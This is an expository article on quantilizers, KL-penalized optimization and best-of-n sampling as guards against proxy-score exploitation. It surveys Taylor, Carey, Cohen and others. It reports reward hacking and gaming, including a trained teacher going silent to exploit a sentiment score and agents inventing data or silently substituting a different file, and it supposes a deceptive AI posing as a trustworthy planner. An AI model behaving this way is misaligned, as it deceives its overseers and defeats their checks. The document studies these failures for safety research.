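For a fixed t, the way to maximize the expected score is to multiply the top-scoring plan's probability by t, then do the same for the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other rule leaves a good plan below its limit while giving some probability to a worse one, so moving probability to the better plan would raise the expected score. The optimal procedure is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

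For example, suppose the hospital's generator draws from the best 1,000 plans but gives the best one a 1% chance instead of 0.1% because it looks promising. That plan is now 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the generator's worst case is as bad as that of a quantilizer with q = 0.01. That quantilizer would give each of the best 100 plans a 1% chance, so its average score would be higher.

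Instead of planning for an adversary, which may seem too pessimistic, a designer could assign a probability to each goal that people might really have and maximize the expected score over all of them. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* argues that this only replaces one problem with another, because the designer then has to specify the uncertainty correctly. I think this is a good reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on such probabilities, but a designer who knows something about the hidden harms can often do better by using that knowledge. If harmful hospital plans nearly always involve changes to patient records, the hospital could ban such changes and then accept a smaller q.

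The theorem also shows why the generator should never offer a plan with a base probability of zero. The adversary could give that plan an unlimited cost without changing the average cost of human plans. Any rule that might choose it therefore has no guarantee, but a quantilizer never chooses it.

### Why a penalty for unusual plans isn't enough

A more familiar way to keep plans human-like is to subtract a penalty for unusualness from each plan's score and take the plan with the highest total. For example, the generator might maximize the score plus λ log D(a), where λ sets how much being typical counts.

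This generator always outputs a single plan. If people would write that plan 1 time in 10,000, its probability has risen 10,000-fold, and so has the worst-case hidden harm. In the hospital example, the penalty makes no difference because all 10,000 plans are equally likely and so get the same penalty. The generator would propose striking patients off every time. If the harmful plans were much rarer than the honest ones, a large enough λ would rule them out, but the designer would need to know how large.

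The ratio is far worse for realistic plans. A page of text can be worded in so many ways that any particular page has a minuscule probability, even when plans of that kind are common. Carey makes this point about continuous sets of actions, where each individual action has zero probability. Any method that chooses one action to maximize a weighted sum of score and imitation can then incur an unlimited loss.

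Carey wrote in 2019 that all the published methods he knew for combining imitation with optimization used a weighted sum of some kind. One began with a stage of pure imitation, and another left out demonstrations that were worse than the system's own expected performance. He noted that neither was designed to handle errors in the score. A generator penalized for the KL divergence of its whole distribution over plans is a different design, because it can spread its probability over many plans instead of settling on one.

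### When the score misses benefits as well as costs

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the score leaves out only harms, but a score can also leave out benefits. For example, a plan to phone patients who missed appointments might find people who are seriously ill, a benefit that a score based on average wait would miss. Carey defined a "robust reward problem" to study how much this matters.

In Carey's framework, the true value of an action is an explicit reward, which corresponds to the proxy score, plus a hidden reward that can be negative or positive. The hidden reward is unknown, but the system has human demonstrations whose average hidden reward is at least −k. Carey justifies this bound by arguing that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it. He judges each strategy by its guaranteed performance, which is its expected true value under the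 worst hidden reward that satisfies the bound.

The results depend on what limits the designer can put on the hidden reward. As an illustration, suppose that human plans score 1 point on average, the top 10% score 3 on average, and the best plan scores 6 and has a base probability of 1 in 10,000. Let k be 0.02 points. The guaranteed performance of each strategy is then:

| What the score may leave out | Imitate people | Quantilize with q = 0.1 | Maximize |
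|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of any size, but no benefits | 0.98 | 2.8 | −194 |
| Costs of up to 2 points and benefits of any size | 0.98 | 1 | 4 |
| Costs and benefits of any size | 0.98 | none | none |

With no hidden benefits, the quantilizer's guarantee is its average score minus k/q, which is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. A smaller q would raise the score but also the possible loss. If the top 1% of plans scored 4 on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would guarantee only 4 − 2 = 2. If human plans were worse, with k at 0.5, the guarantee for q = 0.1 would fall to −2, while imitating people would still guarantee 0.5. Quantilizing is most useful when people fairly often write plans that are much better than their usual ones.

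Carey extends Taylor's theorem to allow for hidden benefits of up to c. The quantilizer still gives the best guarantee for some value of q, but that guarantee is lower by a further c(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1 and c = 1, the reduction is 9 points, enough to make imitation the better choice in the example. It is this large because 90% of human plans might each have a hidden benefit of one point, which would let the other 10% have hidden costs of about nine points while the average stayed acceptable. If those 10% also had the highest scores, the quantilizer would sample only from them and get none of the benefits.

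If hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, Carey proves that no strategy can do better than the better of imitating and maximizing. In the table's second row, the worst case for the quantilizer is that every plan in its top 10% has the maximum cost of 2 points, offset by benefits among the plans it discards. The maximizer can't lose more than 2 points either, and it starts with a higher score, so quantilizing lowers the score without improving safety. If the limit were 10 points instead of 2, the maximizer's guarantee would fall to −4 and imitation would be best.

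If hidden costs and hidden benefits can both be unlimited, only exact imitation of people has a guarantee. Any other strategy makes at least one plan more likely than people would and at least one less likely. In the worst case, the more likely plan has an enormous cost and the less likely one an enormous benefit, and the two cancel out in the human average. Suppose people choose equally between two plans, one with a hidden cost of a million points and one with a hidden benefit of a million. People break even on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 that prefers the costly plan loses a million points every time.

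Which of these cases is realistic depends on the task. A system that acts freely in the world could have enormous effects of either kind, some through long and unpredictable chains of consequences, so the case with no limits seems the best fit. For a narrow task such as cutting a waiting list, the benefits of ordinary plans that nobody has thought to score are more plausibly modest. People who know of a large benefit can add it to the score, which leaves less benefit unscored. Carey's experiments with simulated tasks did not follow the theory closely, and he concluded that quantilizing might be useful in many more cases than those with a guarantee.

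### Leaving out the very top slice

If the worst plans tend to have the very highest scores, it seems sensible to skip the highest-scoring plans too. Instead of choosing from the top 10%, the hospital's generator could discard the top 1% and choose from the next 9%. It would then never offer a plan that strikes patients off, because all ten such plans are among the 100 it discards.

*Would it help to cut off the top few percent* concludes that this would probably make a quantilizer-like system safer, given a sensible score and a good base distribution, but that proving it would probably require many extra assumptions. The difficulty follows from the optimality theorem. Choosing from 9% of the probability instead of 10% makes each of those plans about 11 times as likely as under the base distribution, instead of 10 times. If the harmful plans were in the part that the generator keeps, the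 chance of offering one would be 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 100. An ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.09 has the same bound and a higher average score, because it keeps the best plans, so skipping the top slice is a loss if the designer assumes nothing about where the harmful plans are.

Discarding the highest-scoring plans can be the best strategy if the score becomes less accurate fast enough as it rises. This probably happens when the score's errors are independent and heavy-tailed. The designer would still have to know where the score starts to fail to decide where to cut. If harmful plans are spread evenly through the top 10%, discarding the highest-scoring part of that group changes the average quality of the plans but not the chance of picking a harmful one.

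Another variant chooses at random among all plans whose score is close to the best, say within 10% of it. This avoids the mediocre plans that a quantilizer offers if q is too large, but it does worse in the hospital example. If the ten harmful plans bring the average wait down to six weeks and the best honest plan reaches nine, only the harmful plans are in range. The rule sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a plan can become, because very few plans may score near the top.

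Capping the score is safer than either variant, because the generator can remain an ordinary quantilizer. If every plan with a forecast wait below twelve weeks gets the same score, 500 plans tie for first place, ten of them harmful. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that handles ties as Turner and Tadepalli do then offers a harmful plan 2% of the time instead of 10%. If it orders tied plans arbitrarily, the chance could still be as high as 10%, the most the bound allows. With the cap, the hospital can no longer prefer a nine-week plan to an eleven-week one. The improvement disappears if the score reflects how certain a plan is to meet the target, since removing patients from the waiting list is the most certain way to meet it.

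## Where the human-like distribution comes from, and how it can fail

A quantilizer proposes any given kind of plan at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution does. Developers would have to learn that distribution from examples, most likely with a language model trained on human text, so the limit is relative to the model's plans rather than to people's. If 1 in 1,000 human plans removes patients from the waiting list, but 1 in 200 of the model's plans does, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may propose such a plan up to 1 time in 20 instead of 1 time in 100.

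### Asking a language model for a good planner

Adam Jermyn describes this approach in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. The developer trains a model on human-written text, then gives it a prompt stating that the writer is a good person with a certain task and that a description of their plan follows. The model's possible continuations of the prompt make up the base distribution.

The prompt doesn't guarantee that the planner is a good person, because people who aren't good may still think they are, and their plans fit the prompt just as well. Jermyn thinks it is hard to get the intended kind of person reliably. It might be possible if the developer asks only for people who are fairly common in the training text.

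A system that returns a single sample is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. The developer can change the prompt to describe an extremely capable person, which brings the plans closer to the best people can do but raises the risk. Jermyn gives the example of a simulated biologist who invents a very beneficial technology that happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. He points out that this danger comes with anything that makes people more capable.

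Drawing many samples and keeping the best may select plans from a simulated biologist more capable than any who exists, or from a simulation of a real one having the best insight of their life. It may also select plans from a simulated deceptive AI that pretends to be a good human biologist. Suppose such an AI writes 1 in 100,000 of the model's samples, and its plans score very well. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could then offer one of the AI's plans 1 time in 100.

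Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, since whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. One reader replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, when the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. The reader expected flaws in the training distribution to matter much more than the trade-off between filtering and safety. Both points seem right, but flaws in the training distribution are harder for a hospital to address, because it can choose q but can't easily inspect what the model has learned.

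*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws a related distinction between imitating people and predicting them. There is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it learned from. A model that predicts people might do better, because a prompt can describe circumstances in which more capable people would exist, though its outputs still can't exceed what some conceivable person could produce. The less the described person resembles anyone in the training text, the more the developer relies on the model extrapolating beyond its data.

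### Close to the imitator, far from the people

A KL limit on a generator keeps it close to the learned imitator, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the generator need not stay close to the people being imitated, even if the imitator is good.

KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the generator and people can each have a small divergence from the imitator while the generator's divergence from people is large. Suppose hospital planners never propose falsifying appointment records, but the imitator gives such plans a probability of 1%. A generator that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it. The people's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats, because the imitator gives 99% of its probability to plans people propose. Yet the generator's divergence from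 the people is infinite, because it sometimes proposes plans they never would. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the other two divergences are.

The cause is the direction in which training measures the error. Training on human text minimizes the KL divergence of the human distribution from the imitator's. This penalizes the imitator heavily for giving almost no probability to something people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never do. An optimizer can then seek out the things people never do. In the example, a KL budget of 1 nat would let the generator propose falsified records more than a third of the time.

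### Why an imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal learner would make such errors in new situations. Their ideal is a Bayesian imitator, which starts with a large set of hypotheses about how people choose their actions and gives more weight to those that predict well. In their version, known as Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight.

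Any program that predicts the hospital's planners well has a longer variant that copies it until something unprecedented happens, such as a merger with another hospital, and from then on does whatever maximizes the proxy score. The two programs make identical predictions until the merger, so past data cannot change the ratio of their weights, which depends only on the extra code. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. The same construction works for every program in the set, so after the merger the imitator assigns a probability of at least about one in a million to maximizing the score, even if the planners would never do it.

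A generator with a KL budget can use that millionth. If it switches to maximizing when the merger happens, its KL divergence from the imitator rises by at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. This increase happens only once, because the first few maximizing actions raise the probability the imitator gives to programs that maximize, and so to further maximizing actions. The generator can also behave exactly like the planners until the merger and save its whole budget for that moment.

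The general theorem holds for any objective and any unprecedented event. For any target below the best achievable score, some strategy beats the target with a KL divergence no greater than the length of the extra code. That code describes the objective, the event and a number that depends on the target, and it includes a fixed search procedure that Cohen and colleagues call small. An objective such as the sum of rewards takes very little code to describe. The bound does not depend on the amount of training data or on how long the generator runs.

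More data does have an indirect effect, because the events that remain unprecedented become harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. One reason is that some future moments always have short descriptions, such as the writing of the billionth plan. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet road conditions that nobody has recorded, despite their developers' enormous datasets.

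Changing the measure of distance would not help. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how rare the plans that gain it were. A generator limited in this way moves probability only to the plans with the highest scores. In the hospital example, a limit of 10% would let it raise the chance of striking patients off from 0.1% to about 10%, even if it started from the planners' true distribution. A KL limit at least keeps a plan's probability at zero if the base distribution gives it zero.

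The theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats would fail, because real language models only loosely resemble Solomonoff induction, and even a compact search program would take far more than 20 bits in an ordinary programming language. The evidence at that scale comes from an experiment.

### A teacher that falls silent

Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an openly available language model, to simulate conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusted Mixtral's probabilities to produce the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (word fragments).

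Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty for each token's divergence from the base model. This worked poorly here because once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. The researchers instead designed the network to stay within a KL budget for the whole conversation, measured against Mixtral itself. The budget was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. A quantilizer that used 10 nats would keep about 1 sample in 22,000, and one that used 20 would keep about 1 in 485 million.

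With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. The first few empty replies used up most of the budget, but later ones used little because Mixtral had become more likely to predict them. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used nearly all of that budget to move towards empty replies, with moderate success.

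A budget of 10 nats means, roughly, that the teacher can adopt a habit that Mixtral would show 1 time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just apologized for bothering them. If so, the trained teacher stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was further than that from the people who wrote the text. They inferred this and didn't measure it, since nobody can calculate how likely people would be to write a given conversation. (Transcripts on the web might contain more blank turns than real lessons do.)

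The teachers did no better in longer conversations. Retraining them on 512-token conversations with the same total budget halved the average allowance per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The text as a whole can therefore change a lot even when the average divergence per word is low. This matters for long plans, where a limit per word could allow almost anything.

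GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then compared pairs of transcripts and chose the less optimized teacher most of the time:

| Teachers compared | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Mixtral or 10 nats | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Unmodified Mixtral or 20 nats | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10 nats or 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

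The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The sample of trained teachers is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because its teacher learned to get much less reward than the others. The teacher's silence is also not dangerous. The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple, inhuman habit with a small number of nats. It does not test the claim that the highest-scoring strategies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score.

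In a forum discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compared the result with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The commenter wondered whether it would help to apply the KL penalty at several scales, so that a text has to look normal both token by token and in summary. For example, a summary of a conversation in which the teacher says nothing would look very odd. This seems worth trying for plans, since a hospital's harmful plans may read normally line by line, but nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

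### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps only the hypotheses whose weight is still reasonably large compared with the combined weight of the higher-weighted ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it.

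Suppose two hypotheses about the hospital's planners remain. One assigns 70% to weekend clinics, 30% to temporary staff and 0% to falsified records. The other assigns them 50%, 40% and 10%. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each plan, so it proposes weekend clinics 50% of the time, temporary staff 30% of the time and never falsified records. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks a person what to do.

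If the true description of the planners is among the remaining hypotheses, the imitator can't give any action a higher probability than the planners do. Any generator within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the planners, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the planners would never take, so no finite budget allows the generator to take it. By keeping hypotheses with smaller weights, the designer can make it as likely as they want that the true description always stays in the set. But the hypotheses in a larger set disagree more, so the imitator asks for help more often.

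*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the probability of asking for help falls to zero, because the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum over all time. The fall may be slow. A probability of t^−0.4 at step t would satisfy the theorem and still be about 6% after 1,000 steps. These interruptions are a serious drawback for a system that acts by itself, but they matter less for a plan generator, because a person is going to look at its output anyway.

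The pessimistic imitator is not yet practical because it is impossible to compute exactly and nobody has a good approximation. Developers could train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. This approach would need a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities, and models trained on the same text may well share the same mistake. The published version of the paper, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still presents the pessimistic imitator as a theoretical alternative.

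Other researchers have applied pessimism to the score instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a model of human ratings fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. A system trained on it performed better without a KL penalty than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to best-of-n sampling and proves that this helps in a simplified setting. Both approaches reduce the reward for finding the imitator's mistakes, but neither makes the imitator more accurate.

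A simpler alternative is to use the imitator without an optimizer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they think several arguments that even a very advanced imitator of people could cause human extinction fail. Their view fits the 2024 result, in which the imitator's small errors become dangerous only when an optimizer searches for them.

One commenter in the forum discussion objected that any such approach works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that past behaviour may be no harder to extrapolate than past rewards. The first replied that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it are nothing like what they would do themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection, and describe their remedy as a way to reach "decently-superhuman" performance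 without catastrophe.

### How human-like trained models still are

The 2024 paper states that all leading language models learn by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that keeps them near a purely predictive model. This is no longer true. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models that GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained without the penalty. His own group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward of its command-line agent, TMax, so the final recipe leaves it out. Developers can omit the penalty partly because programs check many of the answers, for example by running tests on code. Rewards from such checks are harder to exploit than a model of human ratings, but they aren't available for a hospital plan.

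Reinforcement learning has some tendency to keep a model near its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert cites evidence that training on a model's own samples tends to find solutions closer to the original model than training on fixed examples does. But the silent teacher was also close to its imitator, so this kind of closeness doesn't guarantee humanlike behavior.

A KL penalty doesn't preserve the variety of the base distribution. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) started from a model that could answer database questions in five different styles. After reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty, most of its answers were in a single style. If the five styles were equally common to begin with, dropping four of them raises the KL divergence by only 1.6 nats. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the base to the trained model, preserved much more variety. However,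 *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that in common settings both directions lead to a loss of variety. For a hospital, this could mean that nearly every proposal is some version of weekend clinics, even if each one is typical of what people would propose.

Comparisons with people suggest that current systems have already moved some distance from the human-like distribution. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measured how much the mix of words in an essay changed during revision, on a scale where 0 means no change. When people revised their own drafts, the changes clustered around 0.2 to 0.3. All three language models in the study changed the words much more, and GPT-5 mini changed them nearly three times as much as people did. The models also used more nouns and adjectives and fewer pronouns. The study tested finished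 products, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from reinforcement learning, and a change in vocabulary need not mean a change in the plan.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to planning. They recorded 48 professionals and four AI agent systems doing the same 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design, and broke each recording into a sequence of steps. The agents' steps showed some promising similarity to the people's, but the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design, where people mostly worked by eye in ordinary software. Some agents invented data to produce a plausible result. In other cases, an agent that couldn't read a file the user had supplied looked for a different one and used that instead. So a plan can resemble a human plan in outline but contain a step that a competent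 professional would not take. A base distribution is supposed to make such hidden risks rare. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Training the next model on the selected plans

Even an accurate base distribution can shift if developers keep retraining it. Suppose the hospital trains each new imitator only on plans that the previous generator offered, and applies the same cap, q = 0.1, each time. If 1 in 1,000 of the original planners' plans strikes patients off, the first generator offers such a plan 1 time in 100, the second 1 time in 10, and the third every time. Each generator stays within its cap relative to its own base distribution, but relative to the original planners, the third is a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

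Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a similar loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Image generators such as Midjourney offer a user four pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and the chosen pictures end up in datasets that can train later models. If users choose among K candidates, one round multiplies any picture's probability by less than K. With four candidates, five rounds multiply it by less than 1,024. As K grows, t rounds of choosing become equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty whose weight is 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round even though nobody changes a setting. If the loop continues, the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward.

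They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images and learned from a selected 2,500 of them. When selection favoured aeroplanes, the model came to generate mostly aeroplanes. When it favoured images that a classifier recognized with confidence, whatever their class, the classes still became unevenly represented, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A score that seems neutral can therefore change which kinds of plan the generator offers.

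Adding original data back in each round limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the original distribution stays bounded if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates and a 20% share of selected outputs, the bound is 1.4 nats for any number of rounds.

The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer, with 1/q in place of K. If selected plans make up 5% of the hospital's training data and q = 0.1, the share of plans in the base distribution that strike patients off never rises above 0.19%, and the generator offers such a plan at most 1.9% of the time. If selected plans make up half the data, the share grows from 0.1% to about 0.6%, 3% and 14% over three rounds of retraining, after which the generator always offers such a plan. The outcome depends on whether original plans dilute the selected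 ones faster than selection, limited by the cap, concentrates them.

A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested using the drift deliberately. The developer would keep asking for the work of a fairly good biologist while feeding outputs back into training, so that the model's idea of fairly good work rises over time. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden jump from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, but he didn't find it very comforting because there could be a gradual path from an average person to a dangerous system.

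People's own standards may shift as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who pick among a system's outputs and gradually come to prefer whatever it produces. If the system is retrained without original data, it can settle on any single output with a large enough early advantage, and the users' preferences settle on it too. Adding enough original data in every round leads the system to the same mix of outputs wherever it starts. A hospital manager who has approved three years of similar proposals may therefore be a poor judge of whether the latest one is normal.

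The planners' work also changes as they use AI. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, a quarter of the human activities involved AI tools, so new plans by hospital staff may not be independent of the generator. A hospital that wanted a stable reference would have to keep plans that people wrote before it introduced the generator, and these would become less useful as treatments, staffing and budgets changed.

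## Practical versions of the cap and what experiments found

Developers with a model that imitates human planners still have to make it favour the better plans. They can select among its outputs, usually with best-of-n sampling, or train it further with reinforcement learning, limited by a KL penalty or early stopping. Each of these methods limits how far the generator moves from its base distribution, though none is exactly a quantilizer.

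### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n can return a plan only if that plan is among the n candidates, so no plan becomes more than n times as likely as it was in the base distribution. A quantilizer's bound on hidden harm depends only on this limit on how much likelier a plan can become. Choosing the best of 16 plans therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/16, which is that hidden harm is on average at most 16 times that of the base distribution.

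A quantilizer with q = 1/16 makes every plan in the top sixteenth 16 times as likely as under the base distribution and drops the rest. Best-of-16 makes a plan at the very top 16 times as likely, one at the 95th percentile about seven times as likely and one at the 90th about three times. It returns a plan from outside the top sixteenth 36% of the time. Because it spreads probability more widely, its KL divergence from the base distribution, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is 1.8 nats, against 2.8 for the quantilizer.

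Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study two variants of best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring candidates better odds. A temperature setting adjusts it between ordinary best-of-n and a uniformly random pick. Best-of-Poisson, which they propose, draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of extras with mean μ, then keeps the highest-scoring one. No plan becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as it would be from a single draw.

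Best-of-Poisson comes very close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence. If the score is a plan's percentile, the method's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum needed for the same average score. This makes it useful for language models, where computing the ideal distribution directly is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text.

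With a 16-fold cap on the probability of any plan, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Average score percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 2.77 | 96.9 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 94.1 |
| Best-of-Poisson, 16 draws on average | 1.78 | 93.8 |
| Ideal trade-off between percentile and KL | 1.77 | 93.8 |

The quantilizer gets the highest average score for a given cap on the probability ratio, as Taylor's theorem implies, but it does worse than the other methods for a given KL. A quantilizer limited to 1.84 nats would have to keep the top 16% of plans, for an average percentile of 92. In the hospital example the choice of method hardly matters, because with all four, about 1.6% of the plans offered would strike patients off.

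### KL penalties and extreme scores

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(βs), where s is the plan's score and β sets the strength of the search, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Aouad and colleagues use this "exponential tilting" as an idealized form of such training. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, whereas tilting also uses the size of their scores.

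This difference can matter a lot. Suppose the hospital's 9,990 honest plans all score about the same, and the ten that strike patients off score six points higher. With β = 1, tilting makes each of the ten about 400 times as likely as any one honest plan. The generator then offers one of the ten 29% of the time, although its KL divergence is only 1.4 nats. Best-of-16 has a higher KL divergence but offers one of the ten only 1.6% of the time.

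A developer can avoid this by changing the score. Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, points out that training with a KL penalty produces a quantilizer if the reward depends only on whether a plan passes a threshold. In practice the penalty for failing has to be finite, because an infinite one would break the training. Suppose plans in the top 10% get a reward of 0, all others get −5, and β = 1. The ideal generator then proposes a plan from below the threshold about 6% of the time, and no plan becomes more than 9.4 times as likely.

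Without such a change, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no gain in true value. It does this by slightly raising the chance of the most overrated plans and leaving nearly all of its other behaviour unchanged.

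For example, suppose huge errors give the top one in a million plans an average score of 1,000, and the top one in a trillion an average of 1,000,000. Raising the chance of the one-in-a-million group to 1% adds 10 points to the generator's average score and uses 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of the one-in-a-trillion group to 0.1% adds 1,000 points and uses 0.02 nats. In either case, at least 99% of the generator's plans come from the same distribution as before, so the average true value barely changes. If the scores followed a bell curve, the second change would add less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

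Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan changed the penalty instead of the score. *Correlated Proxies* (2025) defines reward hacking in terms of the correlation between proxy and true reward, and penalizes the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average probability ratio over the generator's outputs, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² rises much faster when a very rare plan becomes common. The one-in-a-trillion change above has a χ² divergence of about a million, compared with 15 for a quantilizer with q = 1/16.

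A limit on χ² also gives a lower bound on how much selection raises true value, based on the correlation between score and true value. Let r be that correlation among plans from the base distribution, and measure both quantities in standard deviations from their averages there. If selection raises the average score by s, it raises the average true value by at least (s − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r, because the part of the score uncorrelated with true value can contribute at most the square-root term to s.

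If the correlation r between score and true value is 0.9 and the scores follow a bell curve, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations and has a χ² of 9, so true value must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With q = 0.01, the formula allows true value to fall by as much as 1.9. If r were 0.99, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 would guarantee a rise of at least 1.3. These guarantees hold however heavy-tailed the errors in the score are, but only if r is known, and an estimate of r from a modest sample can be far too high.

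### Quantilizers in simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, giving each one a proxy score that an optimizer could exploit:

| Task | What the designer wants | Proxy score | What the optimizer learned | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | A car between two hills reaches the finish quickly | Distance to the right | To stay on the right-hand hill | 901 |
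| Hopper | A simulated robot moves forward without falling | Average forward lean | To lean forward and fall over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | A high game score without trapping the ball | Game score | To trap the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey lists two sources of Hopper demonstrations, which add up to 3,735. In each task, the optimizer learned from the proxy score by reinforcement learning. The imitator learned to copy all the human demonstrations, and the quantilizers learned to copy only those with the highest proxy scores, with cutoffs ranging from the top half to the top 1%.

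The quantilizers got a better true score than the optimizer in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger q were not much better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore overstated.

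The theory would have predicted a different result. The quantilizer's guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score there. In Hopper, selecting the demonstrations that leaned furthest forward helped because they also happened to be better.

The small number of demonstrations probably explains some of the disappointing results. Keeping the top 1% leaves about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very few for training a neural network. In Video Pinball, the quantilizers trained on higher-scoring games didn't get consistently higher scores. Carey's results are good evidence that copying selected human behaviour is safer than optimizing a bad score, but weak evidence of how a quantilizer would do with an accurate base distribution.

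### How the true score rises and falls

Experiments with language models have used far more data. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels.

The researchers found simple formulas for the gain in true score (the large model's rating) in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the gain is d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy model. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning the gain is d(α − β ln d), which falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted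 the results up to n = 60,000.

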